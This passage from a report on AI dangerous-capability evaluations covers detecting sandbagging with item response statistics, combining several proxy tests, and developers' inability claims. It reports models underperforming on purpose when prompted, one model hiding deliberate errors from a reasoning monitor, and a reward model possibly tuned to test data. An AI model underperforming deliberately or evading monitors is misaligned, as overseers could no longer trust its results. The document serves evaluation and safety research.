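The standard deviation is 1.43, so l_z is +0.9 for Model A and −3.3 for Model B. Six tasks are too few for a reliable conclusion, but the calculation is the same for a longer test.

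*Simplicity Above Elegance* (Sinharay, 2026) explains why a cut-off of −1.28 for l_z flags too few models. This cut-off would flag 10% of honest models if l_z followed a standard normal distribution, but l_z varies less than that. Evaluators estimate ability from the same results they are checking, so the estimate partly adapts to any odd pattern. They can correct the variance by subtracting (Σ P_i′w_i)² / I from the sum under the square root in step 5, where P_i′ is the slope of the task's curve at the estimated ability and I is the statistical information that the test gives about ability. Alternatively, they can take the cut-off from the scores of real models.

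### How much underperformance the test catches

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took the second approach in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They used 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, where a refusal counts as correct, and set the cut-off at −0.87, so that 10% of 171 ordinary models fell below it. Then they told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every request, some only for the type of harm they handled worst, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. Each version had three wordings.

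| When the model changed its behaviour | Runs flagged | Range across the three wordings |
|---|---|---|
| On its weakest type of harm | 28 of 31 | 80–100% |
| After a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 | 90–100% |
| On every request | 11 of 31 | 18–70% |

The statistic caught at least 80% of selective underperformance with every wording, but only 35% of uniform underperformance. The item response model explains the difference. If a model lowers its performance by the same amount c on every task, its chance of success becomes σ(θ − c − b), the same as for an honest model with ability θ − c. It still passes easier tasks more often than harder ones, so its pattern of results isn't unusual.

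To detect uniform underperformance, evaluators need an estimate of the model's ability from before the underperformance began. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared a new 40-question estimate with an earlier one and flagged 84% of the uniform runs. The measured "ability" in these runs rose because the models were refusing more, whereas a model hiding a dangerous skill would get a lower estimate. Using both tests, they caught 94% to 97% of runs in each of the three groups. A newly trained model may have no earlier estimate, and the comparison shows no change if a model also underperformed on the earlier test.

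Underperformance can look uniform or selective depending on which tasks are in the matrix. A model that deliberately fails every cyber task looks uniformly weak on a test with only cyber tasks. Evaluators can expose the selective failure by adding harmless tasks that need the same skills, such as finding ordinary bugs in code.

Multiple-choice tests offer another check, because a model that doesn't know the answers should score at chance. One that scores well below chance must know some of the answers and be avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser has about a 1% chance of getting 15 or fewer right. But small models told to underperform in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) favoured certain answer positions rather than avoiding the correct answers. Shuffling the options can reveal this habit, though *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor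 in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) warns that a sophisticated model could imitate a real guesser's accuracy and spread of answers.

### What a flag means

The 80% figure may be too optimistic for real sandbagging. The models were following a simple prompt, and nobody had trained them to evade detection. The test also measured willingness to refuse rather than a dangerous skill. Each combination of wording and condition had only ten or eleven runs.

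Even if the figure carried over, most flags could be false. Suppose one run in 50 involves deliberate underperformance and the test catches 90% of those runs, with a 10% false-positive rate. Then only about 16% of the flagged runs would be real cases.

A flagged model may have an unusual mix of skills. Land and Bikel found that reward models, which AI developers use to score other models' answers, did relatively well at judging preferences and relatively badly on factual questions. One reward model agreed with wrong answer keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suspect that it was trained on the test data or that its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but they note that they can't tell which from the responses alone.

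An order violation is itself an unusual pattern, so evaluators who remove every flagged model from the population may remove the violations they are trying to count and underestimate the miss rate. They should correct or exclude a result only if a transcript, a rerun or a repaired task shows what went wrong. When the flagged model is the one under test, they can set aside the inability claim without knowing whether the model is sandbagging or merely unusual, because in either case its failure on an easy proxy is poor evidence that it would fail at something harder.

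## Requiring several dissimilar proxies to fail

Evaluators can give a model several proxies and claim inability only if it fails all of them, so that a chance failure on one task doesn't make a capable model look incapable. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant on a basic scenario about controlling a machine inside a simulated network, and on an expanded version with further steps. The model failed the basic scenario in all 16 trials but succeeded at least once on the expanded one. Luck may explain this, but an evaluator who had run only the basic scenario would have been wrong to conclude that the model couldn't complete the expanded one.

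Under the opposite rule, evaluators raise the alarm only if the model passes every proxy, so one failure is enough to clear it. Suppose there are three proxies with independent results, and that a capable model fails each one 10% of the time while a harmless model passes each one 15% of the time.

| | Claim inability only if the model fails all three | Raise the alarm only if the model passes all three |
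|---|---|---|
| Capable model wrongly cleared | 0.1% | 27% |
| Harmless model not cleared | 39% | 0.3% |

A capable model fails all three proxies with probability 0.1³, or once in 1,000, but it fails at least one with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The opposite rule, which clears a model that fails any one proxy, therefore clears about 270 times as many capable models. That rule is useful for showing that a model *has* a capability, because a harmless model hardly ever passes every proxy. But it is worse than a single proxy for ruling a capability out, and it gets worse with every proxy that evaluators add.

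The all-must-fail rule also prevents developers from making some true safety claims. A harmless model has a probability of 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%, of passing at least one of the three proxies, and a single pass rules out the claim.

### Failures with a shared cause

The figure of once in 1,000 holds only if the proxies fail independently. Suppose that a fifth of a capable model's failures on each proxy have a cause that makes it fail all three, such as an agent program that it can't operate properly. The shared cause then strikes 2% of the time. To keep the total at 10% per proxy, the chance of failing a proxy for some other reason must be 8.2%. With c for the chance of the shared cause, q for the chance of a separate failure and k for the number of proxies, the chance of failing all of them is

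c + (1 − c)qᵏ.

For three proxies this is about 2%, some twenty times worse than once in 1,000.

| Number of proxies | Capable model fails all, independent failures | Capable model fails all, a fifth of failures shared | Harmless model passes at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% | 28% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% | 56% |

Adding proxies can never lower the chance of clearing a capable model below c. Going from three proxies to five barely lowers that chance, but it leaves many more harmless models uncleared.

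A model that underperforms on purpose is the worst case, because it can fail every proxy at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform strategically without being detected. OpenAI notes that such findings come largely from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade its monitors. If a model underperformed this way unprompted, several dissimilar proxies would give no more protection than one.

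Evaluators can test the rule directly by treating the whole set as one proxy, which a model passes if it passes any proxy in the set. The set's miss rate is then the share of capable models that fail every proxy. But if none of 30 capable models fails them all, the upper bound on the set's miss rate is still 9.5%, the same as for a single proxy with no violations. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% in this way would take nearly 3,000 independent capable models. Any claim that the set misses only one capable model in 1,000 therefore relies on multiplying the proxies' separate miss rates, and is only as well supported as the evidence that the proxies fail independently.

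### Measuring dissimilarity

The obvious measure of similarity, the correlation between models' scores on two proxies, is misleading. Strong models do better than weak ones on almost everything, so any two useful proxies will correlate. An evaluator who insisted on a low correlation would end up with tasks that have nothing to do with the capability. The better measure is how strongly the results still correlate after general ability has been removed:

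1. Estimate each model's ability from tasks other than the proxies.
2. Use the fitted item response model to predict how often each model should pass each proxy.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual success rate. The difference is the *residual*.
4. For each pair of proxies, correlate the residuals across models.

If two proxies have a high residual correlation, models that do unexpectedly badly on one also tend to do unexpectedly badly on the other. Psychometricians call this statistic Q3 and have used it since the 1980s to find test questions that share something besides the ability being tested. Step 1 matters because a model's residuals roughly sum to zero if the same tasks are used to estimate its ability. With three proxies, the average residual correlation would then be about −0.5, whatever the proxies had in common.

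When scores are roughly continuous, evaluators can calculate the residual correlation from three ordinary ones. If r_AB is the correlation between proxies A and B, and r_A and r_B are their correlations with ability, it is

(r_AB − r_A r_B) / √((1 − r_A²)(1 − r_B²)).

In an invented example, models have to find a flaw in a program, answer questions about network settings, and repair a damaged database.

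| Pair | Correlations with ability | Correlation with each other | Residual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flaw and network questions | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Program flaw and database repair | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The two pairs look about equally similar until ability is controlled for. Finding a flaw and repairing a database are different subjects, but both tasks might run in an agent program that cuts off long outputs, which may make some models do badly on both. A shared grader, token limit or tendency to refuse could have the same effect. Different subject matter is therefore not enough, and a different format isn't either, because a quiz and a practical exercise may both depend on the same obscure fact. GLM-5.2's different lags on short cyber tasks and simulated attacks suggest that format sometimes matters, but evaluators have to measure whether it does.

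Ordinary correlations can't settle the question, even when they are fairly low. Jin and colleagues took correlations of 0.33 to 0.56 between their three measures as a sign that the measures captured distinct constructs, but they did not first remove the effect of general ability.

Even a low residual correlation can matter. In the shared-cause example, the correlation between failures on any two proxies is only 0.18, which most researchers would call weak, yet it makes the three-proxy rule twenty times less reliable. A correlation this small is also very hard to detect. If evaluators observe a correlation of zero across 30 capable models, the true value could easily be as high as 0.36. They would need more than 100 independent models to distinguish 0.18 from zero with any confidence. A high residual correlation is therefore a good reason to reject a pair of proxies, but a low one is only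 weak evidence that the two fail independently.

Simply multiplying the proxies' failure rates is wrong even if their residual correlation is zero, because a model's ability affects its result on every proxy. Suppose half of the capable models are barely capable and fail each proxy 18% of the time, while the other half fail each one 2% of the time. The average is still 10%, but 0.3% of capable models now fail all three proxies, compared with 0.1% if the models were identical. Among the barely capable models, 0.6% fail all three. Evaluators should do the calculation for barely capable models, as they should for a single proxy.

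### Traits and methods

Psychologists faced a similar problem with personality tests, where two questionnaires may agree only because both are questionnaires. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations. Different measures of one trait should agree, which Campbell and Fiske called convergent validity. These measures should also agree more than measures of different traits that share a method. If they don't, the scores reflect the method more than the trait.

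Evaluators can build the same matrix for proxies. Suppose they test two skills, finding flaws and moving between machines, each with both written questions and a practical exercise. The invented figures below are residual correlations.

| Pair of proxies | Residual correlation |
|---|---|
| Same skill, different method | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| Different skill, same method | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| Different skill, different method | 0.05 |

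Here, whether two proxies fail together depends much more on the test method than on the skill tested. Written questions on both skills would tend to fail together. Written questions about flaws and a practical exercise in moving between machines would be a far better pair.

Campbell and Fiske wanted measures of one trait to agree, whereas the all-must-fail rule requires failures to be independent. These aims can both be met if the proxies agree because they all depend on the dangerous ability, and their remaining errors have different causes. A task that correlates with nothing is dissimilar to the other proxies, but capable models will often fail it, so failing it is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

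Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, give similar practical advice. They recommend covering different types of software flaw, attack contexts and programming languages, so that uneven progress doesn't surprise evaluators. They also recommend overlapping tests, because a capable model may fail a test that contains a hidden assumption about how to solve the problem. They leave open how an evaluator could verify that a set contains enough similar challenges for failing all of them to show inability. Counting the capable models that fail every challenge gives a partial answer, limited by the small number of capable models.

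### Why philosophers value varied evidence

Philosophers of science have long held that varied evidence supports a hypothesis better than more evidence of the same kind. Jonah Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) explains that variety helps when a new test can separate the hypothesis from a rival that accounts equally well for the results so far. When Robert Brown saw particles from pollen jiggling in water in 1827, one possible explanation was that they were alive. Testing pollen from more plants could not have ruled this out, but testing powdered minerals did, because they jiggled too.

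A model may have failed a proxy because it lacks the skill, because it refused, or because it couldn't use the tools. Failures on ten more proxies with the same tools would fit a lack of skill and trouble with the tools equally well. Testing the model on a single proxy with different tools can distinguish the two. On this view, whether two proxies are dissimilar depends on which explanation for the failures the evaluators are trying to eliminate.

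*Bayesian Epistemology* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2003) describes an exception to the usual preference for varied evidence. If an instrument is either reliable or produces random readings, several matching readings from it are evidence that it is reliable. They can therefore support a hypothesis more than matching readings from several different instruments. This gives evaluators a reason to repeat a noisy test, but it doesn't justify relying on one test, because a bad proxy seldom behaves randomly. For example, a grader that rejects correct answers gives the same result every time, so a long run of failures doesn't show that the proxy works.

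### How developers combine evaluations

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still described as the foundation of its approach in May 2026, comes fairly close to the all-must-fail rule. It gives each automated test an *indicative threshold*, a score set in advance to signal that a model may have reached one of two dangerous levels of capability, High or Critical. If the tests do not cross their thresholds, the company's Safety Advisory Group "may conclude that the model does not have High or Critical capability". The group can also conclude that a model has reached one of these levels, or ask for deeper research such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. Its decision also reflects the totality of the evidence, so it can use judgement in either direction. The framework doesn't specify what must follow when one test crosses its threshold and the others don't.

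OpenAI has used the opposite rule for cyber capability. In its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, it wrote that "excelling on all three evaluations is necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. The three evaluations were capture-the-flag exercises, a benchmark of flaws in web applications, and a set of simulated networks. OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It associated one evaluation with each skill.

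GPT-5.2-Codex had OpenAI's best result so far on the capture-the-flag exercises and solved eight of 11 network scenarios, but OpenAI judged it too inconsistent for a High rating. It failed two scenarios that the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had solved. It was the first model to solve another scenario, by a route the designers had not intended.

OpenAI's reasons support "not sufficient" much better than "necessary". It points out that the exercises follow scripted paths and that the simulated networks lack real defences, so a model could do well on them and still fail against a real target. But the three tests are necessary only if no dangerous model could do badly on any of them, and their narrowness makes that less likely. For example, a model that was poor at attacking web applications but excellent at attacking operating systems would fail the web benchmark. Past incidents are also weak evidence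 about what AI systems will need, because people carried out those attacks. Under the framework's definition, a model can also qualify as High by automating the discovery and exploitation of important flaws, without carrying out a whole operation.

OpenAI repeated the rule in May 2026 for GPT-5.5 Instant but rated the model High, because its results closely matched those of GPT-5.4 Thinking. The model solved 10 of 13 network scenarios. OpenAI's cyber sections don't define "excelling" numerically, so outsiders can't tell whether the model met the rule or OpenAI was more cautious than the rule required. Comparing a new model with one already rated High is a sensible safeguard, because it prevents one odd failure from clearing the new model.

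In biology, the same system card describes mixed results and also gives a High rating. GPT-5.5 Instant scored above the median expert on one set of laboratory questions and below the expert marks on two others. On a fourth set, it passed only if refusals and evasive answers counted as successes. OpenAI reported the score both ways to avoid underestimating the model. Counting refusals as passes fits the all-must-fail rule, because a model's refusal to attempt a proxy can't support a claim of inability.

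By August 2026 OpenAI was applying a stricter standard to the most serious cyber level. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in its Astra model. It paused any Astra work that did not meet stronger security requirements. OpenAI therefore had to show that the capability was absent, as the all-must-fail rule also requires. On September 1, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, which a model can reach either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or by devising and carrying out new attacks on hardened targets.

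If a model can meet the definition by either of two routes, evaluators must include proxies for both in the set, because a model that fails a proxy for one route may still be capable of the other. They can claim inability only if the model fails proxies for both.

OpenAI's tests of Astra for Critical biological capability show how proxies that look varied can fail for the same reasons. The four proxies concern viral shells used in gene therapy, a human protein, how viruses enter cells, and how viruses that infect bacteria evolve.

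| Proxy | Astra's best score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging of viral shells | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Effects of changes to a protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Entry of viruses into cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of viruses and bacteria (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra missed all four thresholds. Yet every proxy requires the model to predict laboratory results that it hasn't seen, so a model that designs well but predicts poorly could fail the whole set. A survey of 14 outside experts informed three of the thresholds, so if those experts judged too strictly, all three may be too high. OpenAI describes the thresholds as preliminary and plans to cover more routes to harm.

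On the shell and cell-entry proxies, Astra scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But when the nonprofit SecureBio tested protein design, two versions of Astra were the first models to produce workable proteins within the limits SecureBio set on time and computing power. The contrast suggests that prediction tasks alone can miss progress in design, though SecureBio's result doesn't show that Astra has Critical capability.

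Anthropic used a broader mix of methods for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, running about ten kinds of biological evaluation that included trials with human participants, expert red-teaming, knowledge questions and computational tasks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes the company's conclusion that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". ASL-3 is a set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons that can cause mass casualties. Anthropic applied the protections as a precaution, without having established that the model could give that much help.

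Anthropic has since moved away from deciding by thresholds alone. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the policy version Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall risk. In its first Risk Report under that version, Anthropic considers what the models can do together with the measures that limit the danger. This may give a better picture of the total risk, but outsiders will find it harder to identify which test results would have changed the decision.

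Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The article adds that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer register gains in capability. If every strong model passes a proxy, the all-must-fail rule can never clear a strong model, so evaluators need harder proxies, calibrated against the new threshold.

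According to Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind's approach matches each capability threshold to a score on a suite of tasks. If that score is an average, the approach follows neither rule. A model could pass one highly relevant task and still fall below that score because it failed nine others. Evaluators who report an average should therefore also list every task the model passed.

### Choosing the next proxy

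The best proxy to add is the one that catches the capable models the current set misses, even if another proxy has a lower miss rate on its own. Suppose 40 models in a population can do the stand-in and 60 can't, and the evaluators already use two proxies.

| | Current pair | Adding candidate A | Adding candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's own miss rate | – | 5% | 20% |
| Capable models that fail the whole set | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
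| Harmless models that the set clears | 45 of 60 | 40 of 60 | 36 of 60 |

Candidate A misses only two capable models, but the current pair also misses both. Candidate B misses eight, all of which pass at least one of the other proxies. B is the better addition, although it would leave the developer unable to clear four more harmless models. The choice depends on only four models, so the evaluators should confirm B's advantage on models they didn't use to choose it.

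If no capable model fails every proxy in the current set, the counts can't guide the choice of a new one. Evaluators can instead list the ways a capable model might fail them all, and look for a proxy that avoids the most plausible of these. If the set consists of prediction tasks, the new proxy might be a harmless design task that a laboratory can check. Before making any of these refinements, evaluators should cover any route to the harm that the set misses.

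Developers should choose the set of proxies before testing the new model. OpenAI retired two older biological proxies on which Astra had also scored below the threshold, and it had begun replacing them before it tested Astra. One of them had a file setting whose name revealed how many correct answers each question had. In the cyber tests, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that it may have seen in training. OpenAI then built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor. Developers should respond to a suspicious pass by building a new version of the proxy, because dropping it would let them remove whichever result defeats the claim.

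Sometimes changing an existing proxy is better than adding another. In the shared-cause example, three proxies miss 2.1% of capable models because one agent program can make a model fail all of them. Moving one proxy to a program without that problem reduces this to about 0.3%, provided that the proxy's own miss rate stays at 10% and its failures become independent of the others. The chance that a harmless model defeats the claim stays at 39%.

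## Writing the inability claim and knowing when to withdraw it

When a new model has failed every proxy in a calibrated set, the developer still has to write a claim that outsiders can check. A sentence such as "the model lacks dangerous cyber capability" gives them little to check. The table shows what a more useful claim about an invented model would contain.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
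| Model | One named checkpoint, in its helpful-only version, with its agent program |
| Target step | Breaking into a company's well-defended network without human help |
| Proxies | Three tasks chosen before testing, all of which the model failed in ten attempts each |
| Elicitation | 50 million tokens per attempt, with scores at half that budget for comparison |
| Stand-in | Taking over a practice network of 20 machines |
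| Population | 40 models, including ten from different families that can do the stand-in |
| Miss rate | One of those ten failed all three proxies: 10%, with an upper bound of 39% |
| Failures among incapable models | 27 of 30, or 90% |
| Argument from stand-in to target | Each known difference between the networks, and whether it makes the attack easier or harder |
| Withdrawal | The events that end the claim |

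The developer should also publish the response matrix, so that others can recalculate the miss rate with different pass marks or without a model whose results they distrust. If the tasks are too sensitive to describe, an outside evaluator can check them privately.

The claim has to name the exact version of the model because versions can behave very differently. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused a task about evading biological screening when OpenAI's external filters were off. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request, so testing that variant would not have measured its skill at the task.

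SecureBio had 18 days between first getting access and delivering its final report. Outside testers can't build a calibration from scratch in that time, but they could check one the developer had already prepared.

### From a failed proxy to a probability

Failing a proxy is weaker evidence of inability when more models are capable, as with Proxy A in the population of 100 models. To apply the same calculation to a single new model, evaluators need a *prior*, the probability that the model was capable before anyone saw its proxy results. With a prior of 20%, 200 of 1,000 such models would be capable, and at a miss rate of 10%, 20 of those would fail the proxies. If 720 of the 800 incapable models also fail, then 20 of the 740 models that fail, or 2.7%, are capable.

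The calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after failure = prior odds × (miss rate / failure rate among incapable models).

Here the prior odds are 1 to 4 and the fraction is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, so the odds after failure are 1 to 36. If the miss rate is 40%, about the upper bound in the example, the odds after failure rise to 1 to 9, or a 10% chance.

| Prior | Chance of being capable, miss rate 10% | Chance of being capable, miss rate 40% |
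|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 31% |
| 80% | 31% | 64% |

The 10% column does not account for how little evidence ten capable models provide, and the 40% column is close to the worst plausible case. Evaluators can instead average over the possible miss rates. If every miss rate was equally plausible before the calibration, the average after one failure in ten is (1 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 17%. With a 20% prior, the chance that the model is capable is then 4.4%.

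### Who sets the prior and the acceptable risk

A developer that wants to release a model benefits from a low prior, so someone independent should set it before seeing the proxy results. A reasonable starting point is the share of models with similar general ability that can do the stand-in. If the new model is stronger than these, the prior should be higher. The developer can also report the result for several priors, so that readers who disagree with the chosen one can use another.

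Someone must also decide how large a remaining chance is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues treat this as a value judgement that weighs the benefits of AI against the risks, and leave it outside their safety case. The limit should also depend on how the developer plans to release the model. As they point out, nobody can effectively recall an open-source model once others have copied it, so an open release calls for a lower limit.

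*Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (Duvenaud, 2024) describes an attempt to work backwards from the harm. Duvenaud's team at Anthropic measured how well models did in single interactions, such as trying to mislead a person into a bad decision. The team then simulated a year of use, with hundreds of thousands of interactions, to work out where to set thresholds. Duvenaud acknowledged that this still didn't settle exactly where they should be.

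The number of models the calibration needs depends on the limit set for the chance that a model is capable despite failing the whole set. With a 20% prior, bringing that chance below 1% requires a miss rate below about 3.6%. To show this with 95% confidence, evaluators would need to test 81 independent capable models and find that none failed the whole set. With a 50% prior, they would need about 330.

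### Attaching probabilities to the rest of the argument

The 2.7% also depends on the rest of the argument being correct. Goemans and colleagues wrote their template as a set of yes-or-no claims, but suggest developers could give each claim a probability and carry these through to the conclusion.

In the invented example, the argument needs three further claims: the evaluators brought out the model's best performance, the model did not underperform on purpose, and the miss rate carries over from the stand-in to the target step. If each is 90% likely and they are independent, there is a 73% chance that all three are true. If any is false, suppose that the failed proxies are worthless and the chance that the model is capable goes back to 20%. The overall chance is then

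0.73 × 2.7% + 0.27 × 20% = 7.4%.

Even a miss rate of zero would reduce this only to 5.4%. At that point, the developer would gain more from better elicitation or a better stand-in than from adding models to the calibration.

The 90% for honest effort may be too high, because GPT-6 Astra can hide deliberate underperformance when told to. In OpenAI's test with questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

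Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives confidence levels in words. It describes the models as "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and uses "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely" in other claims. Evaluators can combine such judgements only if each phrase stands for a stated range of probabilities.

Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative limit for overall risk because they think developers can't yet reliably tie evaluation results to a numerical one. The 7.4% figure is therefore most useful for finding the weakest part of the argument, and a developer shouldn't present it as a precise estimate of danger.

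### Events that end the claim

Developers should decide in advance when they will withdraw a claim, because withdrawing it may later mean delaying or recalling a product. At least four events should end the claim as written:

- A model that can do the stand-in fails every proxy, and the new miss rate takes the risk above the agreed limit.
- The developer uses a new training method.
- The model's ability is above the range covered by the calibration.
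- The model passes a proxy.

Suppose an eleventh capable model in the invented example fails all three proxies. The miss rate rises from 10% to 18%, and its upper bound from 39% to 47%. With a 20% prior, the chance that the model under test is capable rises from 2.7% to 4.8%. If the developer had set a limit of 3%, the claim would no longer hold.

A new training method can change the order in which models learn tasks. For example, if a developer trained a model on long attacks in simulated networks, without the short exercises that serve as proxies, the model might learn to carry out the attacks before it could pass the exercises. The old miss rate would be a poor guide to such a model, so evaluators would need to calibrate the proxies again on models trained in the same way.

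The same problem arises when a model is stronger than every model in the calibration. The miss rate at its level is unknown, and the old prior is probably too low. A model can become this strong after release, when someone builds better scaffolding or allows a larger token budget. CSIS recommends that government agencies buying advanced AI systems require a new assessment after any material change in performance.

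Once a model passes a proxy, the inability claim can no longer be made, but this doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. In the example, three of the 30 incapable models also passed at least one proxy. OpenAI acted on similar reasoning when it tightened security around Astra before establishing that the model met the Critical threshold for cyber capability. If it had waited, work on Astra would have continued under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

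Developers also need a rule for carrying a claim over to a new model. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 was below its threshold for novel weapons partly because the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had assessed three weeks earlier. This is reasonable for one modest change, but small differences can add up over several models. Evaluators should compare each new model with the last one that had a full assessment, as well as with its immediate predecessor.

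When a developer withdraws an inability claim, it also has to act. Goemans and colleagues propose two written procedures, a revision protocol for updating the safety case when circumstances change and an emergency protocol for taking the model offline. They warn that harm may come faster than a developer can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down.

### The 2025 forecast and the claims of 2026

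In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Lawrence Chan of METR expected developers to argue instead that a model can't do dangerous things while people are watching it closely.

The prediction came true within months for known biological weapons. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, published in July 2025, treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, so OpenAI was no longer relying on the claim that the system lacked that level of capability. By September 2026, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon.

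In cyber security, the prediction was somewhat early. OpenAI still rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High in December 2025, but the Astra models reached the Critical level in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged in June that people could use Fable 5 to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) said that cyber and biological safeguards made it possible to offer Fable 5.2 to everyone. Anthropic still made a narrower inability claim in September, writing that it saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities.

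Both companies still made an inability claim for novel biological weapons. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below Critical because it did not reach the threshold on any of the four current proxies. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below its own threshold, though "with some uncertainty".

Claims about AI research were less stable. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High for AI self-improvement. Astra scored 78%, below the threshold, on one test that used 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments. Two and a half months later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

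Anthropic wrote in September that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its researchers, and that it had not measured a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. In November, it also judged Mythos 5.2 to be below its threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to that decision, citing METR's estimate that AI was making research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times.

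Shlegeris was broadly right about the trend, and right about the timing for known biological weapons. Developers still make inability arguments, but now for more serious harms, where calibration is harder because few models can do a suitable proxy task.

### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's capability assessment for GPT-6 Astra compares the model with earlier ones but doesn't calibrate the proxies on a population of models. It doesn't report how often models that can do a harder task fail the proxies. OpenAI set the threshold for most of its High biological proxies at about the 80th percentile of a group of experts.

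Two of those tests show why expert scores can't establish an order of difficulty for models. One covers errors in published laboratory procedures, and the other covers errors in unpublished ones.

| Test | 80th-percentile expert | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Unpublished procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The experts' scores suggest that the published procedures are easier for people, but Astra did better on the unpublished ones. By OpenAI's thresholds, it failed the published test but passed the unpublished one. The groups had only 19 and 12 experts, and scores on two sets of questions aren't strictly comparable. Still, an evaluator who used the published test as a proxy would have wrongly concluded that Astra couldn't pass the unpublished one.

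Developers could start by checking the inability claims they have already abandoned, since they have helpful-only versions of the models they rated High or Critical.

### Expert judgement in release decisions

Experts use *threat modelling* to decide which harms to consider, who might cause them and what help an attacker would need. Calibration can't answer these questions, but the answers determine which proxies and stand-ins are relevant. CSIS argues that evaluators should measure how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm. The same model can create very different risks when used by an established laboratory, which already has equipment and trained staff, than when used by a novice who has neither.

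CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task. Evaluators need laboratory expertise to know whether the main obstacle is writing the procedure or carrying it out.

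Threat modelling can also reveal gaps in a set of proxies. An OpenAI workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity specialists helped the company define five bottlenecks to novel weapons: creative ideas, design, laboratory help, operational help and laboratory automation. All four of its current Critical proxies test design. If an attacker is already good at design, a model might help with another bottleneck, and calibrating the four proxies on more models wouldn't reveal that.

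But a developer can also use expert judgement to support a conclusion that no result could have changed. According to Mowshowitz, graders in the expert exercise for Mythos 5.2 estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described persistent failures of judgement. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below the threshold for novel weapons, but asked what higher number would have crossed it. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell how close the model came.

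METR (2026) raised a similar problem after reviewing what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which allowed for changes METR expected Anthropic to make, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate estimates from such surveys.

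Duvenaud says that thresholds built from judgements about separate skills were hard to defend. The team spent months trying to specify what combination of hacking, planning and social engineering would make a model dangerous, and felt that it couldn't support the result.

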